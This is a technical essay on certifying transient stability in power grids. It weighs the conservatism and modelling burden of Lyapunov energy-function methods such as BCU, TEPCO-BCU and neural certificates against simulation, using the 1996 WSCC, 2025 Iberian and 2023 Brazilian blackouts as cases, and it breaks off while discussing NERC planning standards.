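Lyapunov's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for stability, so a safe case can fail the test. Damping is one reason this happens. The energy function for the single generator is the same whether or not the model includes damping, so the test does not account for the energy the rotor will lose on its way to the unstable angle.

This hardly matters for a lightly damped generator. Suppose the generator in the earlier example loses 2 percent of rated power to damping for every 1 percent of excess speed. A rotor that starts at 30° can then recover from an energy of about 1.17, which is only 7 percent above the critical value of 1.096.

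With heavy damping the gap becomes very large. *Lyapunov Functions Family Approach to Transient Stability Assessment* (Vu and Turitsyn, 2016) uses a two-bus example with the same equilibria, 30° and 150°, but with so much damping that swings die out almost at once. The energy test passes a rotor at 30° only if its excess speed is below 1.05 radians per second. Integrating the equation of motion shows that the rotor recovers from any excess speed up to about 2.6 radians per second, at which it has more than six times the critical energy.

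On a network with many generators, the lowest-pass method also rejects safe states that are moving toward a higher pass. Vu and Turitsyn give a three-generator example in which the critical energy is about 0.196. The method rejects a state with two and a half times that energy, 0.494, although simulation shows that the system recovers from it.

The controlling-point methods reduce this second kind of conservatism but don't remove it. Yang and colleagues applied BCU, the method that searches for the controlling point through a reduced model, to six faults on a standard 39-bus test network with simple generator models. Without line losses, its estimates of the critical clearing time were too short for all six faults, by 8.9 percent on average and 22 percent at worst. With losses, which require an approximate energy function, they were too short by 18 percent on average, and the worst estimate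 was 0.147 seconds against a true value of 0.221.

Yang and colleagues also shrank the gap by moving the state forward a few short time steps after the fault clears and using the energy there, instead of the energy at the moment of clearing. The estimate then accounts for any energy that damping removes during those steps. Six steps cut the average error from 8.9 to 5.6 percent without losses and from 18 to 7 percent with them, and took 11 to 16 percent more computing time. They prove that, given an exact energy function, the estimated boundary approaches the true one as the steps continue. But the steps simulate the recovery, so running enough of them to remove all the conservatism would require the simulation that a direct method is supposed to avoid.

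### What a rejection costs

An operator that treats every rejected case as unsafe has to change how it runs the grid until the case passes. This usually means sending less power down a line or taking less from a generator, and buying the difference from a more expensive generator elsewhere.

If the protection takes 0.25 seconds to clear a fault, the exact calculation allows the single generator to run at up to 83 percent of its rating. The table shows how much it could produce if a conservative test underestimated its critical clearing time by a fixed percentage. The 9 and 18 percent rows use the average BCU errors from Yang and colleagues, and the last row uses the error of the simulation-free bound.

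| Underestimate of critical clearing time | Highest output that passes, as a share of rating | Output given up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | None |
| 9% | 77% | 7% |
| 18% | 70% | 15% |
| 53% | 38% | 54% |

No operator would accept the underestimate in the last row, and even the 18 percent underestimate would be expensive at a large power station. But an underestimate costs money only where transient stability is the tightest limit. If a line would overload before the generator reached 70 percent of its rating, an 18 percent underestimate would cost nothing.

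*Transient Stability Evaluation of a 12,000-bus Power System Data Using TEPCO-BCU* (Tada, Takazawa and colleagues, 2005) shows how a stability requirement raises fuel costs in a small test system. Two of the system's four generators have a main cost coefficient 10 percent higher than the other two. When the program had to keep an energy margin of at least 0.2 for stability, it found a schedule that met the requirement, but the fuel cost went up. Some of that cost is worth paying, because the cheapest schedule was not secure. But a conservative test also rejects schedules that are already secure, and the operator then pays for more expensive ones unnecessarily.

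Simulation can also be too conservative, because limits that operators set in advance are often lower than the grid needs on the day. Tada and colleagues claim that operators could reduce their margins by a factor of 10 or more by assessing stability on-line instead of off-line. They give no calculation for the figure, so it seems more like a sales argument than a measurement. The claimed benefit comes from when the operator runs the study, so a fast enough simulator could provide it too.

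### Sharper methods and their assumptions

The method that uses the lowest pass is sound when its energy function is exact, but Yang and colleagues call it too conservative for industrial practice. The sharper methods accept more safe cases, but each relies on assumptions that are hard to check on a real network.

*Clarifications of the BCU method for transient stability analysis*, published by Llamas, De La Ree Lopez and colleagues in February 1995, gave counterexamples to BCU. New monitoring equipment had let engineers follow a disturbance from the control center, and they were trying energy methods to predict the outcome in real time. In several of the studies, BCU appeared to predict stability for swings that turned out to be unstable. Wrongly passing an unstable case can bring down the grid, which is much worse for an operator than the money a conservative method wastes on false alarms.

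Three months later, Hsiao-Dong Chiang and Chia-Chi Chu published a theoretical foundation for BCU on grid models with small losses. Counterexamples don't refute such a theorem, because they may have violated its conditions, but that doesn't help an operator who can't tell in advance which cases violate them.

The disputed condition was one-parameter transversality, which requires certain surfaces to cross rather than touch in every model in the series linking BCU's reduced model to the full one. Paganini and Lesieutre addressed this condition in *Generic Properties, One-Parameter Deformations, and the BCU Method* (1999).

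Mathematicians often defend a transversality condition by calling it generic, meaning that it holds for almost every system and that a tiny change restores it wherever it fails. This defense is reasonable for a single model but much weaker for a continuous series of models. If two surfaces cross at one end of the series and miss each other at the other, they must touch without crossing somewhere in between, and a tiny change to the series only moves where in the series this happens.

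*Boundary properties of the BCU method for power system transient stability assessment* (Chu and Chiang, 2010) later replaced the condition. It shows that, under "certain mild conditions", the full and reduced models of simple power systems have the same unstable equilibria on their stability boundaries. Fifteen years after the counterexamples, BCU's inventor was still working out which assumptions the method needs.

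The theory behind the direct methods has also needed repair. In 1988, Chiang, Hirsch and Wu published the theorem that divides the boundary of a stability region into pieces, each belonging to one unstable equilibrium. *Calculating Domain of Attraction Boundary of Power Systems* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fisher and colleagues later found a flaw in one of the theorem's lemmas. The conclusion still holds, but only under stronger assumptions.

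Wu and colleagues also warn about the approximate energy functions that engineers use for networks with losses. Numerical errors may make such a function increase along the system's motion, which violates Lyapunov's second condition and can lead to a wrong conclusion about stability.

Their own approach calculates the edge of the stability region itself, which would remove conservatism altogether. They did this for one two-generator system and two three-generator systems, using a reduced model that contains only the angles. In one of the three-generator systems, part of the edge belongs to an oscillation that repeats forever. An exact energy function would rule out such an oscillation, so none exists for that model.

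### The TEPCO-BCU trial

The best evidence on how conservative BCU is at full scale comes from Tada and colleagues' tests of a program that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) developed with Chiang and others. The program first applies a series of quick BCU-based checks, called classifiers, and then runs a BCU-guided simulation on the cases they leave unresolved.

The test network had 12,000 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect) and 1,300 generators. The list had 199 contingencies, and the format allowed each one to remove up to 16 pieces of equipment. Tada and colleagues also simulated every contingency with a detailed model and compared the results.

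| TEPCO-BCU result | Contingencies | Stable in detailed simulation | Unstable in detailed simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 184 | 184 | 0 |
| Flagged | 15 | 13 | 2 |

The program passed 184 of the 197 stable contingencies, or 93 percent, and flagged both unstable ones. An operator who simulated only the flagged cases would have reached the same verdicts with 15 detailed simulations instead of 199. On this evidence, conservatism alone can't explain why operators stayed with simulation.

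Only two contingencies in the trial were unstable, so it gives little evidence of how often the program misses one. A program that missed half of all unstable cases would still catch both about one time in four. The people who ran the trial had also built the program, so they had an interest in the result.

The 93 percent also came partly from simulation rather than the certificate. The classifiers settled 163 cases and the BCU-guided simulation handled the other 36, so the classifiers passed at most 163 of the 197 stable contingencies, or 83 percent.

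The proof also does not cover the detailed model. An exciter supplies the current that magnetizes a generator's rotor, and its controls affect how well the generator stays in step with the grid during a swing. BCU could not handle the exciters' full control diagrams, so Tada and colleagues modeled each exciter with a single gain and a single time constant. They state that they can prove the link between this simplified model and BCU's reduced model, but not the link between the simplified model and the detailed one, for which they rely on numerical studies.

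In the 12,000-bus trial, the program never overestimated a critical clearing time. However, the simplified exciter might overstate the margin in a few cases close to generators with a fast type of voltage regulator. A remedy was still being developed.

Whether the method was practical also depended on how well the model represented damping. Many Japanese generators have stabilizers that damp their swings. When Tada and colleagues left these stabilizers out of the simplified model of TEPCO's 3,000-bus network, the results became too conservative to be practical. They fixed this by giving each generator an equivalent amount of mechanical damping.

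Tada and colleagues report inconsistent times for detailed simulation. In the text, they say that simulating one contingency took about 600 seconds, but their table gives an average of 6,695 seconds and a minimum of 866. TEPCO-BCU averaged about 18 seconds, so it was either about 33 times or about 370 times as fast. Either way, it saved a lot of computing, but the full list of contingencies would still have taken about an hour on their computer. They concluded that TEPCO-BCU needed to be faster for on-line use on a network of this size.

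Kyesswa and colleagues provide a larger set of unstable cases. They screened contingencies with an improved boundary surface method and planned to simulate the ones it flagged. The ranges in the table cover test runs on each network, and both columns use simulation as the benchmark.

| Method and network | Safe cases passed | Unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO-BCU, 12,000 buses, 199 contingencies | 93% | 2 of 2 |
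| Boundary surface, 118-bus test network, 488 contingencies | 90–98% | 100% |
| Boundary surface, German grid model, 6,971 contingencies | 96–99% | 93–100% |

These pass rates are close to TEPCO's, although Kyesswa and colleagues describe the method's conservatism as notable and say it needs more work. The last column is more worrying. On the model of the German transmission grid, the method missed up to 7 percent of the unsafe cases in some runs, so it was not conservative enough for screening.

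### Choosing from a family of functions

Vu and Turitsyn try to reduce conservatism without giving up the proof. The ordinary energy function is one of many functions that satisfy Lyapunov's conditions near the stable equilibrium, and each certifies a different region as safe. A state is therefore safe if it lies in at least one of these regions.

Their functions have the form:

V = ½ xᵀQx − Σ Kᵢⱼ (cos δᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ sin δᵢⱼˢ)

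Here x lists how far every angle and speed is from its stable value, δᵢⱼ is the angle between generators i and j, and δᵢⱼˢ is its stable value. The matrix Q corresponds to inertia and the numbers Kᵢⱼ to line strengths. Setting them to the grid's actual values gives the ordinary energy function. Other choices are valid if they satisfy a set of matrix inequalities, which standard optimization software can solve.

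Unlike the energy function, the new functions are guaranteed to decrease only while the angles between generators stay within certain bounds, so the method also has to show that the system can't leave those bounds. It finds the lowest value of V among the points where the system could leave. Any state inside the bounds with a lower V is safe.

To test a particular state, the program starts with one function and checks whether it certifies the state. If not, it searches for another function that gives the state a lower value, and repeats the check. In the three-generator example above, this search found a function that certified the state the energy test had rejected. The method also needs only the state at the moment the fault clears, whereas the controlling-point methods need the path the system took during the fault.

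Finding the lowest value of V exactly becomes very hard on a large network. Vu and Turitsyn offer an easier calculation that uses tighter bounds on the angles, but it certifies fewer cases as safe. In their two-bus example, the threshold for V falls from 0.775 to 0.207. In their largest test, on a 39-bus network with 10 generators, a laptop constructed a function in about 2.5 seconds, but they did not measure how many safe cases the function passed. The model assumed no line losses and perfectly constant voltage at every generator.

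The simulation-free bound of 0.1175 seconds comes from an extension of this method, so using a family of functions doesn't guarantee a tight bound. Vu and colleagues present the extension as a way to certify the easy cases with little computation, leaving the rest to other energy methods or to simulation.

### Learned and optimized certificates

More recently, researchers have used computers to search much larger sets of functions, such as polynomials. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is never negative, so an optimizer can look for a polynomial V where both V and its rate of decrease can be written this way. The optimizer then enlarges the certified region as far as it can. *Impact of Reduced-Order Modelling on Sum-of-Squares Region-of-Attraction Certification* (2026) applies this approach to the converters that connect solar farms and batteries to the grid. Wu and colleagues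 note that the computation grows dramatically with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial.

Another approach trains a neural network to act as the Lyapunov function. In *Neural-Analytic Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis*, Han, Xu and Zhang (2026) add neural networks to the ordinary energy function, with separate networks for each type of bus, line and pair of buses. Because every grid of the same kind can reuse these networks, the function doesn't need retraining when a line goes out of service. Training penalizes the function for increasing along the system's motion and for certifying too small a region.

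On a 5-bus system, the new function certified a visibly larger region than the ordinary energy function did. Han and colleagues also checked the new function along 1,000 stable trajectories on each of four systems, with 5, 14, 39 and 118 buses, and found that it behaved as an energy function should, within a small tolerance. The model again had simple generators and no line losses.

A trained function is a certificate only if someone proves that it meets Lyapunov's conditions everywhere in the region. For small systems, Han and colleagues use a solver that searches the whole region for a counterexample. This search takes too long for large systems, so they check sampled points instead, up to 100 million per system. That is too few to try every combination of two values for 27 variables, and a 118-bus system has well over 100 variables. They argue that proofs on enough small systems, together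 with samples on larger ones, make the guarantee for the larger ones almost certain. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on tests, as a contingency study does.

*Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (2026) makes the same trade more openly. For a single inverter, a classical certificate covered 2.23 percent of the states examined, and a neural certificate with a mathematical guarantee covered 13.8 percent. Fewer than 50 simulations then expanded the neural certificate's region to more than 3.2 times its size, or roughly 44 percent of the states, but the expansion method is probabilistic. The second test system had three inverters.

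A third line of work splits the grid into parts and gives each part its own condition to meet. *Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (2025) describes one such method, which can be used without knowing where the grid will settle after a fault. Its conditions are still sufficient but not necessary, so failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the grid is unstable. Requiring one certificate to cover a whole region may also limit the operating conditions it applies to.

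### Too conservative to use, or to use alone?

The claim that conservatism kept certificates out of control rooms is true only if certificates reject many safe cases, each rejection is expensive, and operators have no easy way to find out which rejected cases were safe.

Whether certificates reject many safe cases depends on the method. The method with the lowest pass rate rejects many, and so does the simulation-free bound. In trials on large networks, the sharper methods passed at least 90 percent of the safe cases. They did so partly by relying on assumptions that nobody had verified for those networks and, in TEPCO's case, partly by using simulation.

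An operator that uses the certificate to set limits has to reduce power flows until a rejected case passes. A rejection matters much less if the operator uses the certificate to shorten a contingency list, because it can then simulate the rejected cases to see whether they are stable. At 600 seconds per simulation, TEPCO's full list would have taken about 33 hours. Running TEPCO-BCU first and then simulating the 15 flagged cases would have taken about three and a half hours. A sound test that passed only half of the cases would still have saved about 15 hours.

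Certificates were too conservative to use alone, so operators still needed simulation. Tada and colleagues acknowledge that after decades of research on direct methods, simulation "cannot be completely replaced". But conservatism doesn't explain why operators didn't use certificates much more widely as a first step, where rejecting a safe case only means running one extra simulation. A false pass is more dangerous than a false rejection in that role, because nobody simulates a case that has already passed. TEPCO-BCU's guarantee against false passes held only for generators with simplified exciters, but the generators on the grid had complicated ones.

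## Modelling burden and the equipment each method can represent

The simplified exciter in the TEPCO-BCU trial illustrates modelling burden, the work of expressing real equipment in the form a method accepts. Modelling burden is separate from model error, but it can cause model error when engineers simplify a device to fit the method.

A simulator needs only a way to calculate what each component does next from the present state. This can be an equation, a lookup table, a time delay, a rule for opening a breaker, or compiled code that the engineer running the study can't read. The value of an energy function must never increase, whatever the grid's components do together, so a single component can make the function invalid. The engineer then has to leave that component out, simplify it or find a new function.

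### Why losses break the energy function

On a network without resistance, generator i sends generator j a power of C · sin(δᵢ − δⱼ), and generator j receives all of it, so the effects on the two rotors are equal and opposite. The work needed to move the rotors from one set of angles to another therefore depends only on the starting and final angles, so each set of angles has a single potential energy.

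Resistance adds a term D · cos(δᵢ − δⱼ) to the power leaving each generator. Swapping the two angles doesn't change the cosine, so this term has the same sign at both ends, and the work now depends on the path the rotor angles take.

Suppose two generators feed a large grid, and D is 0.1 for the connection between them. Both rotors start at the same angle and finish 90° (1.571 radians) further ahead. If they move together, the cosine stays at 1 and the resistive term adds 0.1 × 2 × 1.571, or 0.314, to the energy. If one rotor moves the full 90° before the other follows, the term adds only 0.1 for each rotor, or 0.2 in total. The rotors finish at the same angles with two different energies. Lyapunov's argument needs V to have one value at each state, so the usual energy function no longer works. (A single generator on a large grid escapes the problem, since its angle can only move back and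 forth along one line.)

Engineers usually get around this by assuming a route, such as the straight line that led to BCU's one unsafe answer in the 50-generator test.

The classical model contains only generators, because engineers merge the customers' loads into the network that connects the generators. The power that customers consume then appears in the equations as a loss, so the model's losses are much larger than the few percent of power that high-voltage lines actually lose. Other models avoid this by keeping each load at its own place on the network, but their energy functions usually require a load to draw the same power whatever the voltage, which many real loads don't do.

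### Switching in the middle of a swing

If a relay opens another line while the rotors are still swinging, the equilibrium, the critical energy and the energy function all change.

After a fault of 0.20 seconds, the single generator from the earlier examples passes the energy test with a margin of 49 percent. If a second relay opens another line 0.04 seconds after the fault clears, Pmax falls from 1.6 to 1.1. The generator then loses step, because its energy at that moment is about 0.33 and the critical energy of the weaker network is 0.30. If the relay instead opens the line 0.10 seconds after the fault clears, the generator stays in step, because the stronger network has by then slowed the rotor enough.

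To represent a relay trip in a simulator, the engineer adds one entry to the list of events, or a relay model that determines when the trip occurs. In a direct method, the engineer can calculate a second energy function for the weaker network and compare energies at the moment of switching. However, the engineer still has to simulate the swing to find out when the relay trips and where the rotors are at that moment.

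Limiters cause similar trouble. An exciter can raise a generator's voltage only so far, and when it reaches its limit, a different set of equations applies. Special protection schemes are even harder to model. These automatically take a planned action, such as disconnecting a power plant, when a particular line elsewhere on the grid trips. Operators install them to carry more power than the network could otherwise handle safely, so an analysis that omits one doesn't represent the grid as it is actually run.

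Engineers still have to describe these devices for a simulation, and they often write the relay actions in by hand, but a simulator can at least include them.

### What ten companies wanted

*On-Line Transient Stability Assessment Scoping Study* (Vittal, Sauer and colleagues, 2005) asked the member companies of PSERC, an American university research consortium, what they would want from a stability tool for the control room. Ten replied. Most ran grids or power companies, including PJM, the New York grid operator and the Tennessee Valley Authority. The equipment maker ABB and the Canadian research institute IREQ also replied.

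| Feature | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Represent relay operations and the switching that follows | 10 | 0 |
| Represent special protection schemes | 10 | 0 |
| Offer every modelling capability of a conventional simulator | 9 | 1 |
| Filter the contingency list before full simulation | 10 | 0 |

Two of the nine that wanted full modelling capability qualified their answers. One wanted only the models that significantly affect the results, and the other wanted at least to be able to export a snapshot to its usual software.

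The company that answered no argued that a tool for near real-time assessment "does not need the detailed modeling capabilities required for engineering analysis". It worried that copying too much of a full stability program would slow the tool down and make its models harder to maintain. But it still wanted standard equipment models, some capability for unusual ones, and an accurate representation of special protection schemes as long as this didn't hurt performance. A classical energy function would have been too simple even for this company.

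Other replies show why relays mattered so much. One company wrote that many of its limits came from late-cleared faults between one phase and the ground. It also asked whether the tool could work out which extra equipment would disconnect when a breaker failed. In such a case, the engineer mainly needs to study the sequence of switching.

The survey supports the modelling-burden explanation, but its questions covered one feature at a time. Respondents did not have to give up speed or a proof to get more detail, so it was easy to say yes. The last row of the table also suggests that the companies did not object to a fast method that shortened the list, provided a full simulation followed.

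Certificate methods can't represent some equipment, which helps explain why operators didn't use them more widely for screening. A method that can't represent a relay may pass a case in which that relay would cause a collapse, even if the method is sound for the model it uses.

Vittal and colleagues still considered energy methods the most important approach to on-line assessment, and noted that researchers had extended them to detailed generator models and to network models that preserve the grid's real structure. They also proposed rewriting each component's equations in quadratic form, which they expected would make equilibria and energy functions easier to calculate. They left testing this idea to future projects.

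### Inverters and their software

Wind farms, solar farms and batteries have made the modelling harder for both methods. Most connect through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current by rapidly switching direct current on and off. A synchronous generator's response to a fault depends mostly on physics, but an inverter's depends mainly on its software, which varies by manufacturer and is usually secret.

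A typical inverter uses a control loop called a phase-locked loop to track the grid's voltage wave, and injects current in step with that wave. The equation for this loop resembles the swing equation, but the damping varies with the angle and can become negative. When the damping is negative, the energy rises during the swing, which violates Lyapunov's second condition. Inverters also tolerate little more than their rated current, so their software caps the current within milliseconds of a fault. Each cap switches the model to a different set of equations, as an exciter's limit does.

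A manufacturer that wants to keep its control software secret can supply it as compiled code, which a simulator can run at every step. A Lyapunov proof, however, needs the equations. Researchers could run the code many times and fit a function to its behavior, but the result would rest on samples, as do the neural certificates that Han and colleagues could not fully check on large systems.

Conventional stability simulators also cannot represent some inverter behaviour, because they describe the voltage at each point by the size and angle of a smooth 50 or 60 Hz wave. This works well for rotors that swing about once a second, but inverter controls can respond to distortions within a single cycle. In August 2016, faults caused by a wildfire in California led to the loss of about 1,200 megawatts of solar power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's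 reliability standards, investigated and found that many of the inverters had wrongly measured a large drop in frequency because the wave was distorted. A simulator that assumes a smooth wave cannot reproduce this error because it leaves out the distortion.

Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the voltage and current waveforms separately for each of the three phases. A conventional simulator might take a step every 4 milliseconds, or 2,500 steps for a ten-second study. An EMT program with steps of 50 microseconds needs 200,000. Engineers therefore often use EMT only for the part of the grid near the inverters and a simpler model for the rest. They also need working code from every manufacturer involved, and someone has to update it when the manufacturer changes the software.

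NERC's *Power System Model Validation* (2010) said that "if a new device cannot be modeled, it should not be interconnected." It added that companies had to be able to share models across the whole grid, and that owners could not treat them as proprietary. These were a task force's recommendations, but in October 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the American regulator, directed NERC in Order No. 901 to write binding standards for inverter-based plants. The order gave NERC until November 2025 to submit standards on sharing model data and validating models, and until November 2026 to submit standards on planning and operational studies. It calls for all of them to be in force by 2030, so in 2026 North American operators are still partway through the change.

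These rules add to the burden of simulation. But they also show that when equipment is hard to model, regulators demand better models rather than asking manufacturers to build equipment that fits an energy function.

### Designing equipment to fit the proof

Nobody can redesign a steam turbine to make a stability certificate possible, but inverter manufacturers can write control software for which a suitable function exists, and perhaps they should. Doing so would move much of the modelling burden from the grid operator to the company that knows the equipment best.

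One way to do this is to set a stability condition for each device. Passivity is a well-known example. A device is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has taken in plus what it had stored at the start. If every device is passive and the network connecting them is too, their total stored energy never increases, so it can serve as a Lyapunov function for the whole grid. A new solar farm that meets the condition can then connect without anyone redoing the proof. (Power plants obviously supply energy, so engineers apply the condition to departures from normal operation.)

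The 2025 work on compositional certification gives each part of a grid its own condition. In principle, a manufacturer could check its own inverter and report only that it meets the condition. This would address the secrecy objection better than EMT simulation does, because the operator wouldn't need even a compiled copy of the code.

There are still serious gaps. A lot of modern equipment holds its power constant, so it draws more current when the voltage falls, which violates passivity. A laboratory test of an inverter covers only the cases the laboratory tries, so someone with access to the software has to do the proof. The condition also doesn't cover a relay that disconnects the inverter. Researchers have so far tested only small systems. The largest in the 2026 study that expanded neural certificates for inverters had three inverters.

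The modelling burden on inverter grids comes partly from how manufacturers design inverters and what grid rules require of them, so it isn't a permanent barrier to certificates. For equipment already connected, operators can run the code in a simulator, but they have no certificate that covers it.

### The collapse that the model missed

Even when a method can represent a device, engineers may represent it incorrectly. On August 10, 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated the event with the standard model that the region's utilities used for stability studies. The simulated grid stayed stable, and its swings died away.

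The real event began when a heavily loaded line near Portland, Oregon, sagged close to a tree. About five minutes later, two smaller parallel lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to trip because the protection on their exciters malfunctioned. Power on the lines between Oregon and California started to swing, and the swings grew for about a minute until those lines disconnected.

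Kosterev and colleagues gave the simulator the correct sequence of failures and carefully matched the power flows just before them. It still calculated a drop in frequency only 60 percent as large as the recorded one and no gradual decline in voltage. They made five changes to the model:

- They replaced a simple model of the direct-current link between Oregon and Los Angeles with one that included its real controls. During the event, these controls had made the swings worse.
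- They added automatic generation control, the central system that adjusts power plants to restore frequency. It had raised output at plants further north, which put more stress on the lines.
- They stopped large steam turbines from responding to the drop in frequency, because many of the real ones hadn't responded.
- They added the voltage controls of plants on the lower Columbia River.
- They represented part of the customers' load as motors, such as those in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

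The revised model came close to the recordings. A negative damping value in the table means that the swings were growing.

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Simulated frequency and damping |
|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After automatic generation control acts | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the grid breaks up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

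At the last stage, each recorded swing was about 62 percent larger than the one before, compared with about 49 percent in the simulation.

This is a good match, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the engineers knew the answer in advance. After the first four changes, the simulated swings still had too much damping, and they then adjusted the load until the results improved. Later events tested the model more independently. In August 2000, the same grid had another poorly damped oscillation, and according to NERC, engineers needed several more changes to reproduce it, most notably to the stabilizer data. After some faults, stalled air conditioners held the voltage down for several seconds, but in simulations with the revised load model, the voltage recovered at once.

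Some of the original errors were basic. After the 1996 blackout, the region required tests of all generators larger than 10 megawatts. Engineers who visited the plants found that some stabilizers in the model were out of service and some exciters had been modeled as the wrong type.

Because of the errors, operators also cut the limit on the California–Oregon lines from 4,800 to 3,200 megawatts, and the limit on the direct-current link from 3,100 to 2,000. They could not raise the limits again until validation studies succeeded. According to NERC, building the starting model of power flows took nearly a year, and matching the event took another six months. Kosterev and colleagues submitted their paper less than a year after the blackout, so either the stages overlapped or NERC's figures are too high. The cuts removed about a third of the capacity on a major corridor, a larger loss than most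 of the conservatism in the BCU tests would have caused.

A certificate based on the standard model would have had the same errors and would probably have been less useful for finding them. The simulator produced curves that engineers could lay over the recordings, and the differences pointed to particular equipment. The engineers could then correct the model one component at a time and rerun the event. With an energy method, they might have had to look for a new energy function when they added the controls of the direct-current link, and again when they added automatic generation control.

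In the corrected model, negative damping makes the equilibrium unstable, so no valid Lyapunov function exists to certify it. A search for one would have failed, but searches also fail for stable grids, so the failure alone would not have shown that this one was unstable.

### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 raises a further problem, because much of the equipment didn't handle reactive power as the rules required. Reactive power is the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. A plant that absorbs reactive power holds down the voltage nearby, and if it stops absorbing, the voltage rises.

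Spain's large conventional plants had to adjust their reactive power to control the voltage. Its renewable plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. When a solar farm produced less, it absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose, and when it disconnected, it absorbed none.

Each day, Red Eléctrica calculates how many conventional plants it needs for voltage control. It says it made this calculation for April 28 as usual, "always assuming that all groups [generating units] comply with the obligations" in the regulations. That assumption was wrong in at least two ways.

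First, some conventional generators gave less voltage support than expected. A rule required them to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75 percent of the time, and ENTSO-E's expert panel found that some did not. Generators that missed the target lost no money. The rule also didn't specify how generators should respond to fast changes, so even full compliance might not have provided the quick response that the grid needed.

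Second, some plants disconnected too early. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's report, some generators had overvoltage protection set below the required limits. Some also tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief rise in voltage pass.

The first large trip, in Granada, shows how these settings affect a contingency study. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) reports that the transmission grid voltage there was less than 418 kilovolts before the trip and 424 afterwards. The Spanish grid could operate at up to 435 kilovolts, but other plants began to disconnect after the trip. If an engineer had simulated the loss of the Granada transformer with every plant following the rules, the voltage would probably have stayed low enough for those plants to remain connected,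 and the case would have passed.

Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the plants, and parts of its account are inferences. It suggests that transformers inside the plants adjusted too slowly, leaving the voltage higher on the plants' side than on the grid's. For several of the later trips, it had no measurements from the point of connection. The panel's findings also don't put all the blame on the plants. Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts was higher than the 420 used in most of Europe, and the rules required some older plants to stay connected only up to 435. The margin between normal operation and disconnection was therefore very small or zero, even for plants that complied.

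Red Eléctrica lists the day's failures as a series from N-1 to N-12 to support its claim that the event far exceeded N-1. This count overstates what a simulation would need to cover, because by Red Eléctrica's own account each disconnection raised the voltage and so helped to cause the next. A simulator with the correct protection settings can calculate these later failures from the first, so an engineer doesn't have to list them as separate contingencies. The first failure was the loss of one transformer, which is an ordinary contingency.

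The investigators show that engineers could learn a lot from simulation once they had better data, but not that such a study would have given a timely warning. In the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The final report also found that more inertia would not have kept the peninsula in step with the rest of Europe, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes this finding to rebut claims that a lack of inertia caused the collapse.

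A classical energy function could not have given warning of this cascade under any settings. It assumes a constant voltage at every generator, so it can't represent the rise in voltage that drove the cascade. A more elaborate function could include changing voltages, but it would still need a separate model of the protection relays.

The number of plants available had also changed since the day-ahead study. According to the trade publication Enlit, the Spanish government found that Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten synchronous plants for voltage control and that the number finally connected was the lowest of the year. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that one of the two plants assigned to the southwest withdrew the night before and Red Eléctrica didn't schedule a replacement. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for this review, and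 both have an interest in where the blame falls. But according to pv magazine, Spain's energy minister similarly told reporters that the operator had not scheduled enough generation to control an overvoltage.

EPRI also notes that the reports it reviewed don't document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. Those reports included the panel's factual report from October 2025 but not its final report. EPRI's account therefore leaves it unclear whether a dynamic assessment was running that morning and what it showed.

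Earlier events had suggested that the assumptions were wrong. On April 22, voltages in southwestern Spain rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, passed 440 kilovolts in places and caused some grid users to disconnect. Enlit reports that the panel found repeated mismatches between the reactive power operators expected and what they got, including before April 28. Engineers could have used these records to validate models, as American engineers did after 1996. NERC describes a similar mismatch from June 2004, when the model of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona supplied nearly 50 percent more reactive power than the real generators did.

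Brazil's blackout of August 2023 is a clearer example of simulation giving false reassurance. EPRI reports that the models of inverter-based plants in the operator's real-time tools were inaccurate, so the operator didn't know the grid was at risk. A single 500-kilovolt line tripped, nearby lines followed, and about 30 million people lost power. The tools were the right kind and could represent the plants, but engineers had given them the wrong description of how the plants behaved.

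## Auditability and what regulators ask to see

The Brazilian operator's tools may have done every calculation correctly and still produced a wrong result, because their models were inaccurate. An outsider reviewing a stability study therefore has to check whether its premises are true, as well as whether its conclusion follows from them.

The premises are the model of the grid, the operating point and the list of contingencies, and the inference is the step from these to the verdict. The outsider can check the inference in a simulation by testing whether the program solved the equations accurately, and in a certificate by testing whether the function V meets Lyapunov's conditions for the model. Neither check can reveal that a relay at a solar farm is set differently from the one in the model.

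Auditability is an outsider's ability to inspect, repeat and challenge the evidence for a safety claim. If regulators find simulation studies easier to audit than certificates, that could explain why operators kept using simulations. The best evidence on this question is what regulators ask operators to hand over.

### The North American planning standard

The companies that plan North America's transmission grids must follow NERC standard TPL-001-5.1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*. Every year, each planner assesses whether its part of the grid would keep working through specified kinds of failure in the years ahead. If it would not, the planner must write a plan to fix the problem.

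Under Requirement R1, the model must include existing equipment, planned changes and demand forecasts. Requirement R4 covers stability studies, which "shall be based on computer simulation models" that use the data from R1. This wording seems to settle the choice of method. Breaking this rule is a "Severe" violation, the same level as skipping three or more of the seven categories of failure.

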